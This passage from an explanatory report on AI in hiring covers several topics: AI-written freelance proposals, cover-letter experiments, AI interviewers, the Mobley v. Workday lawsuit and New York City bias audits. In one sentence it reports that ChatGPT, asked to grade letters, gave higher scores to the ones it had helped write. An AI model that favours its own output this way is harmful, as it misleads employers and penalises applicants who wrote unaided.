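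Another reason for caution is the size of the estimated gain. Before the launch, a proposal with a tailoring score 0.021 higher had a callback rate only about 0.08 points higher, one-fifth of that gain. The tool may also have made proposals clearer or let workers apply sooner, or the estimate may be too high. Outside this platform, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters without bringing more interview invitations.

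Most users changed little in the AI's draft. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI-written proposals within a minute of clicking on the tool. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. This doesn't prove that editing helps, because workers may edit more when a job suits them. Galdin and Silbert also found that tool-written proposals scored lower on tailoring when workers spent longer on them, so if editing does help, it probably adds something that the tailoring score doesn't measure.

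### The shift towards work history

After the launch, employers gave less weight to tailoring when choosing whom to contact. Cui and colleagues report that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% (51% in their first version). This figure is the fall in a regression coefficient, which measures how much the callback rate rises with tailoring after adjusting for bid, reputation and the individual worker. One standard deviation more tailoring was associated with a callback rate about 0.49 percentage points higher before the launch and about 0.24 points higher afterwards. Even before the launch, tailoring had little influence on any one decision. After it, tailoring was no longer correlated with job offers.

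Cui and colleagues divided proposals into ten levels of tailoring to check whether the fall could have arisen because employers only cared whether a proposal passed some minimum standard. If so, once AI lifted most proposals above that standard, further tailoring would stop mattering even though employers had not changed their minds. Before the launch, however, callbacks rose with tailoring across the whole range, and afterwards the advantage was smaller at every level.

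The weight given to tailoring fell by 51% among employers who had already hired someone on the site, compared with 29% among the others. Few employers hire often enough to learn from a series of disappointing freelancers, so the experienced ones may instead have noticed that proposals looked different from before.

Reputation became more important as tailoring became less important. Its link with callbacks grew by 22%, although its link with job offers did not change significantly. The size of the increase is uncertain, because Cui and colleagues estimated only 5% in the first version of their paper. Galdin and Silbert also found an increase over a longer period. They estimate that the value of one standard deviation more reputation rose from about $28 to $46. Some of that rise may be unrelated to trust in proposals, because the platform lists workers with high reputations first and an employer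 with twice as many applications may not read far down the list.

A shift towards work history hurts people who have none, as Ashlagi and colleagues' model predicts. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, workers who have never had a job on the site get hired about 7% less often without signals, while those with the highest reputations get hired about 2% more often. Neither study measures how AI changed newcomers' actual chances. In the Tuck School of Business article, Galdin suggests that employers could hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. That would let a newcomer show ability without reviews, though it would take more of the employer's time.

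### A private gain and a shared loss

A tool can help its users while making proposals less useful to everyone, because applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs and improving one person's chances lowers someone else's.

Suppose 50 equally good people apply for one job, and an AI-written proposal makes an applicant twice as likely as a non-user to be chosen.

| Applicants using AI (illustration) | Each user's chance | Each non-user's chance |
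|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 2.0% | – |

Each applicant does better by using the tool, whatever the others do. Once everyone uses it, they all have the same 2% chance as when nobody did. If the applicants were not equally good, the employer would also lose a way to tell them apart.

Cui and colleagues' comparison can measure only the advantage that workers with access to the tool had over workers without it. It can't show whether workers as a group gained, and the market totals suggest that they did not. The shares of jobs that led to a chat, a hire and a completed project all stayed about the same after the launch, as did bids and winning bids.

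Workers who avoided the AI Bid Writer also lost some of the benefit of tailoring their proposals. The weight employers gave to tailoring fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, so the 36% drop doesn't cleanly measure the effect on people who wrote their own. Still, an employer who can't tell AI-written proposals from self-written ones has to discount both, and a worker who spends two minutes on a careful proposal gets less credit for it than before.

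### Freelance jobs and human employers

These jobs differ from most employment. The jobs in Galdin and Silbert's sample have budgets of $30 to $250 and typically take a few hours or days. Before ChatGPT, more than three-quarters of the proposals with usable timings took less than two minutes. A letter for a permanent job takes longer to write, so it may have had more information to lose, but employers filling permanent jobs also rely more on interviews. Freelancer.com shows employers a worker's past reviews. Many recruiters don't have such a record, so they have less other information to use when letters lose their value.

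The site also limits how many applications a worker can send each month, from 6 on the free plan to 100 on the cheapest plan that includes the tool. Cui and colleagues think this may explain why they saw no large increase in applications after the launch. Applications might have increased more on a job board without limits.

Other changes could account for part of the results. Language models can write code, so they changed the work itself as well as the applications for it. Comparing workers with and without access controls for changes that affected both groups equally. The 52% fall in the weight on tailoring has no such comparison group, because the tool reached the whole market at once. The fall appeared in the first month after the launch, which makes the tool a likely cause, but GPT-4 was also new at the time and could have contributed.

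As far as anyone knows, the employers in both studies read the proposals themselves. The platform's ranking ignored the text, and neither team reports that employers used AI to read it. These employers began to discount tailored proposals within weeks. A language model used as a screener would not do that unless someone changed its instructions or retrained it, so it may keep rewarding tailored letters, as the screeners that Pagan and colleagues tested did.

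## Experiments with real applicants and recruiters

Researchers can't fully separate the effect of AI-written proposals from the other changes that AI brought using Freelancer.com's records alone. They can isolate that effect by randomly choosing which applicants may use AI or which recruiters know about its use.

### Better letters but no more interviews

For *Labor market signals*, which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February 2026, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 job-seeking students who were close to graduating from two Dutch universities. Each student chose one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC, and had about an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job there. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saw a ten-minute guide to writing prompts. The others saw a guide to LinkedIn and could not open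 any language model. Two recruiters from the company, who did not know ChatGPT was involved, graded each letter and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to invite the student to an interview.

Letters that students wrote with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than those written without it, though this is significant only at the 10% level. They had 37% fewer spelling and grammar errors, but longer words made them harder to read. The gain was larger among the worst letters, at 0.32 standard deviations for the 10th percentile. Because this compares the worst letters in each group, it shows that ChatGPT raised the lowest scores, but it doesn't show that the least able students gained most.

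Interview ratings did not clearly improve with ChatGPT. Without it, 28% of ratings were above 3, and its estimated effect on that share was close to zero. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT did not affect how applicants and employers were matched, but 274 ratings are too few to establish this. The 95% interval around their estimate runs from roughly 14% to 48%.

They explain the result by comparing the parts of the letter that ChatGPT improved with the parts that mattered to recruiters. The last column of the table shows how strongly a better grade for each part was linked to a better interview rating. Figures in bold are significant at the 5% level.

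| Part of the letter | Improvement with ChatGPT | Link with interview rating |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | **0.25** | 0.29 |
| Closing | **0.28** | 0.47 |
| Experience | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Motivation | 0.15 | **0.82** |
| Layout and clarity | 0.16 | **0.53** |

ChatGPT helped most with the introduction and the closing, which are fairly standard in any letter, while recruiters cared most about motivation. Students did request text about motivation in 73% of their conversations. The explanation is plausible, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. For example, the link for the closing is not clearly weaker than the link for clarity.

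The researchers also had ChatGPT grade the letters. It consistently gave higher scores to those it had helped write, without being told which they were. An employer who screened letters with ChatGPT might therefore have given its users an advantage that the human recruiters did not.

### Telling recruiters who used ChatGPT

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues paid 401 human-resources workers, mostly in Britain, to grade five letters each. The letters came from a set of 12, half of them written by students who had used ChatGPT. One group of recruiters received no information about ChatGPT use, another learned that some letters involved it, and a third learned which ones.

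Recruiters could not detect ChatGPT's help. Those who had to guess were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Recruiters who knew which letters involved ChatGPT rated those letters about the same as recruiters who did not know. Among letters written without ChatGPT, the share with a high interview rating rose with disclosure from about 53% to 59%, an increase significant only at the 10% level. Disclosure seems to have helped students who wrote unaided more than it hurt those who used ChatGPT. But when interview places are limited, helping the other students affects ChatGPT users in much the same way as a direct penalty.

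According to the paper's abstract, recruiters who learn about AI use place greater value on high-quality letters by people. Whether this holds depends on the comparison. Among the best third of letters, recruiters with no information about AI use already graded ChatGPT letters 0.48 standard deviations lower than unaided ones. For recruiters who knew which letters were which, the gap was 0.44, so knowing did not widen it. However, these recruiters graded unaided letters significantly higher than recruiters who knew only that some letters involved ChatGPT. The best third contained just four letters, two of each kind, so the quirks of one or two could explain much of these results.

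### Recognising an expert's letter

Cowgill and colleagues tested whether evaluators could tell from job application letters and start-up pitches which writers had real experience. In 2023 they recruited 343 writers online. Those in the hiring experiment had worked in either data science or management consulting, but each wrote a letter for a job in both fields, including the one where they had no expertise. Entrepreneurs did the same with start-up pitches in retail and education. Everyone wrote first without ChatGPT and could then use it for a rewrite.

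The 801 evaluators had hired or invested in the relevant field. Each read eight texts, knew which writers could use ChatGPT, and estimated the probability, *p*, that the writer had experience in the field. The researchers measured accuracy in two ways, where *e* is 1 for an expert and 0 for anyone else:

uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

squared error = (*e* − *p*)²

The main result is that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%. The 4% is the rise in uncertainty, and the 9% comes from the logarithm of the squared error. The average squared error rose by only about 1%, from 0.304 to 0.307, which is not statistically significant.

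The logarithm gives a lot of weight to judgements that are almost exactly right, and ChatGPT reduced these from 22% of all judgements to 19%. But the share of the worst judgements also fell slightly, from 17% to 16%. The evidence that ChatGPT made evaluators less confident is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them less accurate.

Evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. On average, they gave experts a 47% chance of being experts and non-experts a 43% chance. Answering 50% every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' 0.31. In real hiring, a résumé would often show that an applicant had never worked in the field, so the experiment tests what the text reveals better than it tests how often employers choose the wrong person.

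Evaluators seemed to notice that the texts had become less informative. They said they would pay $39.37 for further evidence, such as a background check, when the writer could use ChatGPT, and $37.27 when the writer could not.

Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, by contrast, ChatGPT improved experts' texts more than non-experts'. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that these experts knew their field's English vocabulary and so could direct the chatbot better. Evaluators judged writers from these countries more accurately when the writers had ChatGPT, as measured by the logarithm of the squared error, but the change in uncertainty was not significant.

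### Why older writing software helped

*Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, run before ChatGPT existed. It covered nearly half a million people on an online labour market, and a random group were offered software that pointed out errors in their résumés and suggested corrections, but did not write the text. The jobseekers who got this help were hired 8% more often and at 10% higher wages, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that their employers were less satisfied.

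Wiles and colleagues explain that last finding by proposing that clear writing helps employers see the ability an applicant already has. A good programmer whose résumé is full of mistakes may look careless or be hard to understand, and correcting the mistakes removes a distraction. The finding is hard to explain if good writing is mainly a signal of ability. The software improved the worst résumés most, so employers would then have hired some people who were less able than they seemed, and been disappointed.

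The two experiments on applicants differ in several ways, most of which Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out.

| | Wiles and colleagues | Abbas Nejad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year of experiment | 2021 | 2024 |
| Tool | Corrects the applicant's text | Can write the text |
| Document | Résumé of about 70 words | Letter of about 430 words |
| Errors per 100 words without the tool | 8.0 | 2.8 |
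| Effect on readability | Easier to read | Harder to read |
| Result | 8% more hires | No detectable change in interview ratings |

The results may not conflict. An 8% increase on a base of 28% is about two percentage points, which is far too small for an experiment with 137 students to detect.

If the difference is real, it probably depends on both the kind of help and the applicants. A spelling checker doesn't change an applicant's claims, but ChatGPT can convincingly describe skills the applicant lacks. Only a fifth of the applicants in the 2021 experiment came from English-speaking countries, and Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest that writing help can reveal the expertise of people who know their field better than they know English.

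As with Freelancer.com's AI Bid Writer, part of the gain may have been a loss for competitors without the tool. Employers in 2021 also had less reason to suspect that software had written an application.

### People who review an AI's recommendations

Employers often leave the final decision to a person, who should in principle catch an AI screener's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in AI recommendations. They recruited Americans online, few of them experienced recruiters, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people.

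Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The four qualified candidates were all men with equally good work histories. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore chose either one or two White candidates. Participants did the task once without AI and three times with recommendations that the researchers had invented. The table shows how often they chose two White candidates.

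| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

People followed the recommendations closely in both directions. Even some who said the recommendations were poor or unimportant changed their choices. Half the participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing. Taking the test appeared to shift some choices about 13 points away from common stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

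The experiment made it easy to defer to the AI. Participants had little time to choose among four equally qualified candidates, had no better way to break the tie, and faced no consequences for a bad choice. A recruiter might resist a recommendation to interview someone clearly weaker. The most extreme recommendations were also far more biased than those of the models in most recent audits. Still, the result shows that human review does not reliably remove a screener's bias in close cases, which are the ones where a small bias affects the outcome.

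### An AI interview instead of a letter

Employers who no longer trust letters could interview more applicants, but recruiters' time is expensive. Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) tested whether an AI system can conduct the interviews. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. They randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two.

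The AI interviewer spoke with applicants, identified itself as an AI and followed the same guide as the human recruiters. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and the test.

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
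| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after a month. In a survey, 61% of PSG's recruiters had predicted lower-quality interviews and 48% had predicted lower retention.

Of those who started work, 82% in both groups were still there a month later. (Chicago Booth's article *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage among people who started the job, but that figure is for people who accepted an offer.) Retention rose because the company hired more people from the same number of applicants. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version adds that hired workers' productivity did not decline.

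One reason may be that the AI covered more topics. Half of its interviews included at least ten of the 14 possible ones, compared with a quarter of the human interviews. Recruiters may also have been more lenient towards applicants they had not interviewed themselves, since they gave fewer of them the lowest score. If so, the equal retention suggests that this leniency did little harm.

About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the system had technical difficulties in 7% of cases. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI recruitment systems, notes that the results come from a single provider, labour market and type of job. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which also agreed to provide data for another five years.

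Of the applicants who could choose between the AI and a person, 78% chose the AI. They had lower test scores than those who chose a person, so an employer could treat the choice as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes simulations in which doing so helped employers and stronger applicants but left weaker applicants worse off.

Finishing an AI interview might also signal that an applicant wants the job, as spending an evening on a cover letter once did. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments on an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes. Of the 4,323 applicants invited, only 1,108 completed it, and those who did may have wanted the job more. But an employer who considers only people who finish the interview loses about three-quarters of the applicants, some of whom may be good.

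### Work samples and what applicants can automate

Jabarian and Henkel compared two kinds of interviewer, so their experiment cannot show that interviews select better people than letters do. It also does not show how well interviews would work if applicants used AI to answer. About three-quarters of the applications were remote, and a remote applicant can read AI-generated answers from a second screen.

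Economic theory favours replacing the cover letter with a supervised work sample, in which the applicant does a small part of the job while someone watches. None of these experiments compared the two, so they provide no direct evidence that a work sample works better. The closest thing to one was the test that followed PSG's interviews, though it measured general skills rather than performance of the job's tasks. Recruiters gave more weight to the test's language score when an AI had done the interview, perhaps because they trusted the test more than a conversation they had not been part of.

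The substitutes differ in how easily an applicant could use AI to complete them.

| Substitute for the letter | Can the applicant automate it? |
|---|---|
| Take-home task or unsupervised online test | Yes, often completely |
| Remote interview with a person or an AI | Partly, by reading out generated answers |
| Test or work sample on the employer's premises | Only with hidden equipment |
| Short paid trial of remote work | Yes, but the employer sees the quality of the work it would be buying |
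| Verified work history | No, but newcomers don't have one |

Whether a work sample shows the applicant's ability or a chatbot's depends mainly on whether someone supervises the test. Supervision takes the employer time for every applicant, so it suits a shortlist better than a pool of 400. If the job involves using AI, the employer could allow it in the test and judge what the applicant adds.

### A field test with AI on both sides

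No completed field experiment appears to have varied both applicants' and employers' use of AI and then measured how well the people hired did their jobs. Studies by Abbas Nejad, Cowgill, Wiles and their colleagues varied only the help that applicants received or what evaluators knew about it. Jabarian and Henkel varied only the interviewer, and *Better Together* also changed only the employer's side. The field experiment in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded interviews and AI assessment of the answers, both of which are employers' tools.

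The experiment closest to this report's topic is a trial that began in July 2026. In *AI Integration in Hiring*, Ali and colleagues (2026) plan to assign 1,304 applicants at random to four equal groups. Half of the applicants will receive training in AI skills. An AI tool will assess the CVs of half the trained applicants and half the untrained ones before a recruiter does. The researchers will spend a year following the applicants who are hired, with performance reviews after 3, 6 and 12 months. The trial is due to end in December 2027 and has no results yet.

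Even this trial won't fully answer the question. It randomly assigns training, not AI-written applications, and applicants in every group may already use a chatbot. It will also have far fewer employees than applicants. If employers hired one applicant in ten, each group would contain about 33 employees, and the smallest difference in performance that a comparison of two groups could reliably detect would be:

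2.8 × √(1/33 + 1/33) ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

That is a very large effect for a change in how people apply. A University of Michigan team has registered another experiment, *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, which uses applications for real research-assistant jobs on campus. It varies whether applicants used AI and whether recruiters think they did. However, people, not a model, evaluate the applications.

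## Lawsuits and required audits of systems in use

Outsiders know much less about the screening products that employers buy than about the models that researchers audit. They learn about these products mainly from lawsuits, in which a vendor has to describe its software to a court, and from bias audits that New York City requires employers to publish.

The best-known lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, has run for nearly four years, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools are biased.

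### What the applicants allege

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in a California federal court in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, according to a Reuters report that the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) relays in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which Karvonen and Marks used as an identity cue in their audit. The plaintiffs say that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so the AI may learn the biases of past hiring. Workday disputes this.

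A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias on its own. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. With a 3% chance each time, about one in 21 would be. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read the application, but an employer's fixed rule, such as requiring a licence, can also reject someone instantly.

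The case now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job post and the application, compares them, and gives the employer a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The other two, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a job, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new job. The order does not specify what kind of model does the matching, so audits of GPT or Claude are weak evidence of whether these features are biased.

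### What the court has decided

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* gives the history of the case up to December 2025. HR Dive covers later rulings, as does Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a running list of news reports.

| Date | What the court did |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley rewrite it |
| July 2024 | Rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those about discriminatory effects |
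| May 2025 | Let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim |
| July 2025 | Extended the age claim to applicants whom HiredScore's features had assessed |
| March 2026 | Held that job applicants can bring claims about discriminatory effects under federal age law |
| May 2026 | Refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data |
| June 2026 | Allowed claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim |
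| July 2026 | Refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age law |

The surviving claims rely on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. The plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity.

Workday argued that it only supplies software to the employers who make the decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The same reasoning would not cover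 a tool that only applies criteria the employer has chosen. Lin compared such a tool to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age.

In the 2025 order, Lin also answered a common defence of screening software, that it never makes the final decision. Workday said that its tools do not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin replied that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically, and that an applicant with a "low" rating could count as having been denied a recommendation. Workday warned that hundreds of millions of people might join the case, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. More than 15,000 people have joined.

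### The June 2026 ruling

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin decided that people living outside California could sue Workday under the state's employment-discrimination law. They had alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be held liable for its own conduct under the state law, so the claims do not depend on whether its customers are liable.

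Lin also let plaintiff Jill Hughes pursue a disability claim. Hughes had asthma and had survived cancer, HR Dive reported. She argues that screening software can infer poor health from medical leave or from employment gaps consistent with treatment and recovery. A paired audit that changed only names would miss this kind of bias.

Lin threw out two additions to the complaint because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to make them. One was FaithLinh Rowe's claim that the tools discriminated against her as an Asian American. The other was a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. Lin did not consider whether either had merit.

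The judge also did not decide whether the tools discriminate against anyone. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* calls "a legal 'So what?'" On such a motion, the court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy.

### Workday's reply

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its customers control their own hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Software that doesn't use protected traits can still have a disparate impact, because a graduation date or a gap in employment can correlate with them.

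In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. The existing age group is a collective, which includes only people who sign up. A class can include everyone who fits its definition. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective as well, which would leave each applicant to sue alone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

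- Two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up.
- For most of the 15,000 people in the collective, there is no evidence that the AI scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
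- In their declarations, plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is a poor natural experiment. People joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them, so their experiences would look alike at employers with and without the features even if the features were biased. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' chances at both sets of employers, preferably before and after each employer switched the features on.

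That test needs ages, so the expert's lack of age data is a serious weakness. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could help identify older applicants, and Bone and colleagues used the same cue to signal age in their audit. But someone would first have to obtain the application records.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers can represent a class. According to Law360, she said in January 2026 that the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel".

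### Test results that outsiders cannot see

Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the data from those tests, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request in May 2026. She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted the results to a regulator. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet.

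The plaintiffs also failed to get customers' applicant data from Workday because Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to demand those data from its customers. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data.

Beeler ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for the federal government, because Workday uses the same tools as its customers. These reports count employees by race and sex, so they may reveal a lopsided workforce, but they cannot show which applicants the software ranked low.

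Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend that companies run bias tests under lawyers' direction to keep the tests legally privileged. This is sensible for a company that fears a lawsuit, but if every vendor does it, the people who know most about deployed screeners will have good reason not to disclose what they find.

Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) recommends "replay tests", in which an employer changes the indicator of race, gender or age in past applications and runs them through the system again. This is a paired audit that uses real applications and the employer's actual settings, but it can miss bias that arises from details such as medical leave.

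### A lawsuit about disclosure

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that Eightfold, another hiring-software company, profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). This claim does not require proof of bias.

The plaintiffs rely on consumer-reporting law, which was written for businesses such as credit bureaus and background checkers. Generally, an employer that buys a report on an applicant must get the applicant's permission and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can then dispute mistakes. If an AI-generated profile counts as such a report, an unbiased score could still be unlawful because the applicant never had a chance to see it.

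A win for the plaintiffs could therefore reveal more about screeners in use than *Mobley* has so far, because applicants could compare their profiles with their actual careers. But the court would first have to accept that a score calculated for one employer resembles a credit report. The defendants in both cases are vendors, and the rulings in *Mobley* have not found anyone liable, so Mills's claim that both cases confirm employers' liability for their selection procedures is premature.

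### Federal, state and European rules

Private lawsuits have become more important in the United States because the federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact law. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, had earlier supported Mobley in court. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the guidance the EEOC cited was later deleted. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, even before the order.

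The order changed what agencies enforce, but it did not repeal the laws applicants rely on. Almost a year later, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

Several states have instead adopted rules against algorithmic discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment-discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but replaced it in May 2026.

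Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission can choose to consider anti-bias testing. Employers therefore have some reason to disclose their tests, although the privilege ruling in *Mobley* discourages it. From October 2027, employers must also give notice of a tool's purpose, trade name and the kinds of data it uses.

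The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk, which makes it subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### New York City's required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers and employment agencies to have an independent auditor check their automated hiring tools for bias every year. It covers tools that make hiring decisions or substantially assist with them. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates in advance that they use such a tool. The law does not place these duties on the tool's vendor.

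The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect.

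Using the median can hide a bias that affects real decisions. The imaginary Screener B scored the first group 90 and 50 and the second group 82 and 42. The median of all four scores is 66, and half of each group is above it, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. Yet a cut-off of 85 would exclude the whole second group.

The audits also leave out age and disability. Age is the basis of the largest certified group in *Mobley*, and it produced the most consistent penalty in Bone and colleagues' experiments.

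In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement, up to June 2025, "ineffective". According to Mills, the Comptroller's auditors found that officials had misrouted complaints and reviewed employers' published audits only superficially. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has agreed to carry out most of the auditors' recommendations.

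If the city imposed the fines, an employer could owe more than $540,000 for a full year of unlawful use. The first violation costs up to $500, each later one costs $500 to $1,500, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But the fine for failing to publish an audit does not apply when an employer publishes an audit that shows a low ratio.

### Why the two kinds of audit disagree

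An impact ratio compares the real people who applied instead of matched pairs, so either test can find a problem that the other misses.

If a screener advances 50% of one group and 48% of another, the impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold. A paired audit as large as Gao and colleagues' would easily detect a two-point gap between matched applicants. Among 100,000 applicants from the second group, that gap would mean 2,000 fewer people get an interview.

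Most of the gaps in the experiments described earlier would also pass the guideline.

| Decider | White names advanced | Black names advanced | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in two cities, 2004 study | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 | 0.67 |
| 108 large companies, 2022 study | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | About 92% | About 90% | 2.12 | 0.98 |

Only the 2004 result falls below 0.8. A two-point gap would also produce a ratio below 0.8 if an employer advanced 5% of one group and 3% of the other.

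The opposite can happen when groups of applicants differ. In an invented example, a screener advances 60% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people, whatever their group. In the first group 70% are qualified, and in the second 40% are:

first group: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

second group: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

The impact ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths, yet a paired audit would find no gap because the screener does not use group membership. The difference might come from where the employer advertised or how it defined "qualified". If the employer demands a degree that the job does not need, the paired audit will not detect this because both matched applicants have the degree. A low ratio is therefore a reason to examine the requirements as well as the software.

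### The missing record of who wrote the application

Local Law 144 requires ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but it doesn't require the auditor to record whether applicants wrote their own résumés or used a chatbot. Paired audits of race and gender usually give both applicants much the same text, so they can't detect a preference for model-written applications either.

Such a preference could create a gap between groups. In another invented example, everyone is equally qualified, and a screener advances 60% of applicants with model-written résumés but only 15% of those who wrote their own. If 80% of one group and 50% of another use a chatbot, the screener advances 51% of the first group and 37.5% of the second. The impact ratio is 0.74, which would alert the auditor but not identify the cause. A paired audit that changed only the names would find no difference in how the screener treated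 the résumés.

If both groups used chatbots equally often, the impact ratio would be 1, and the disadvantage to people who wrote their own résumés would not appear in either audit.
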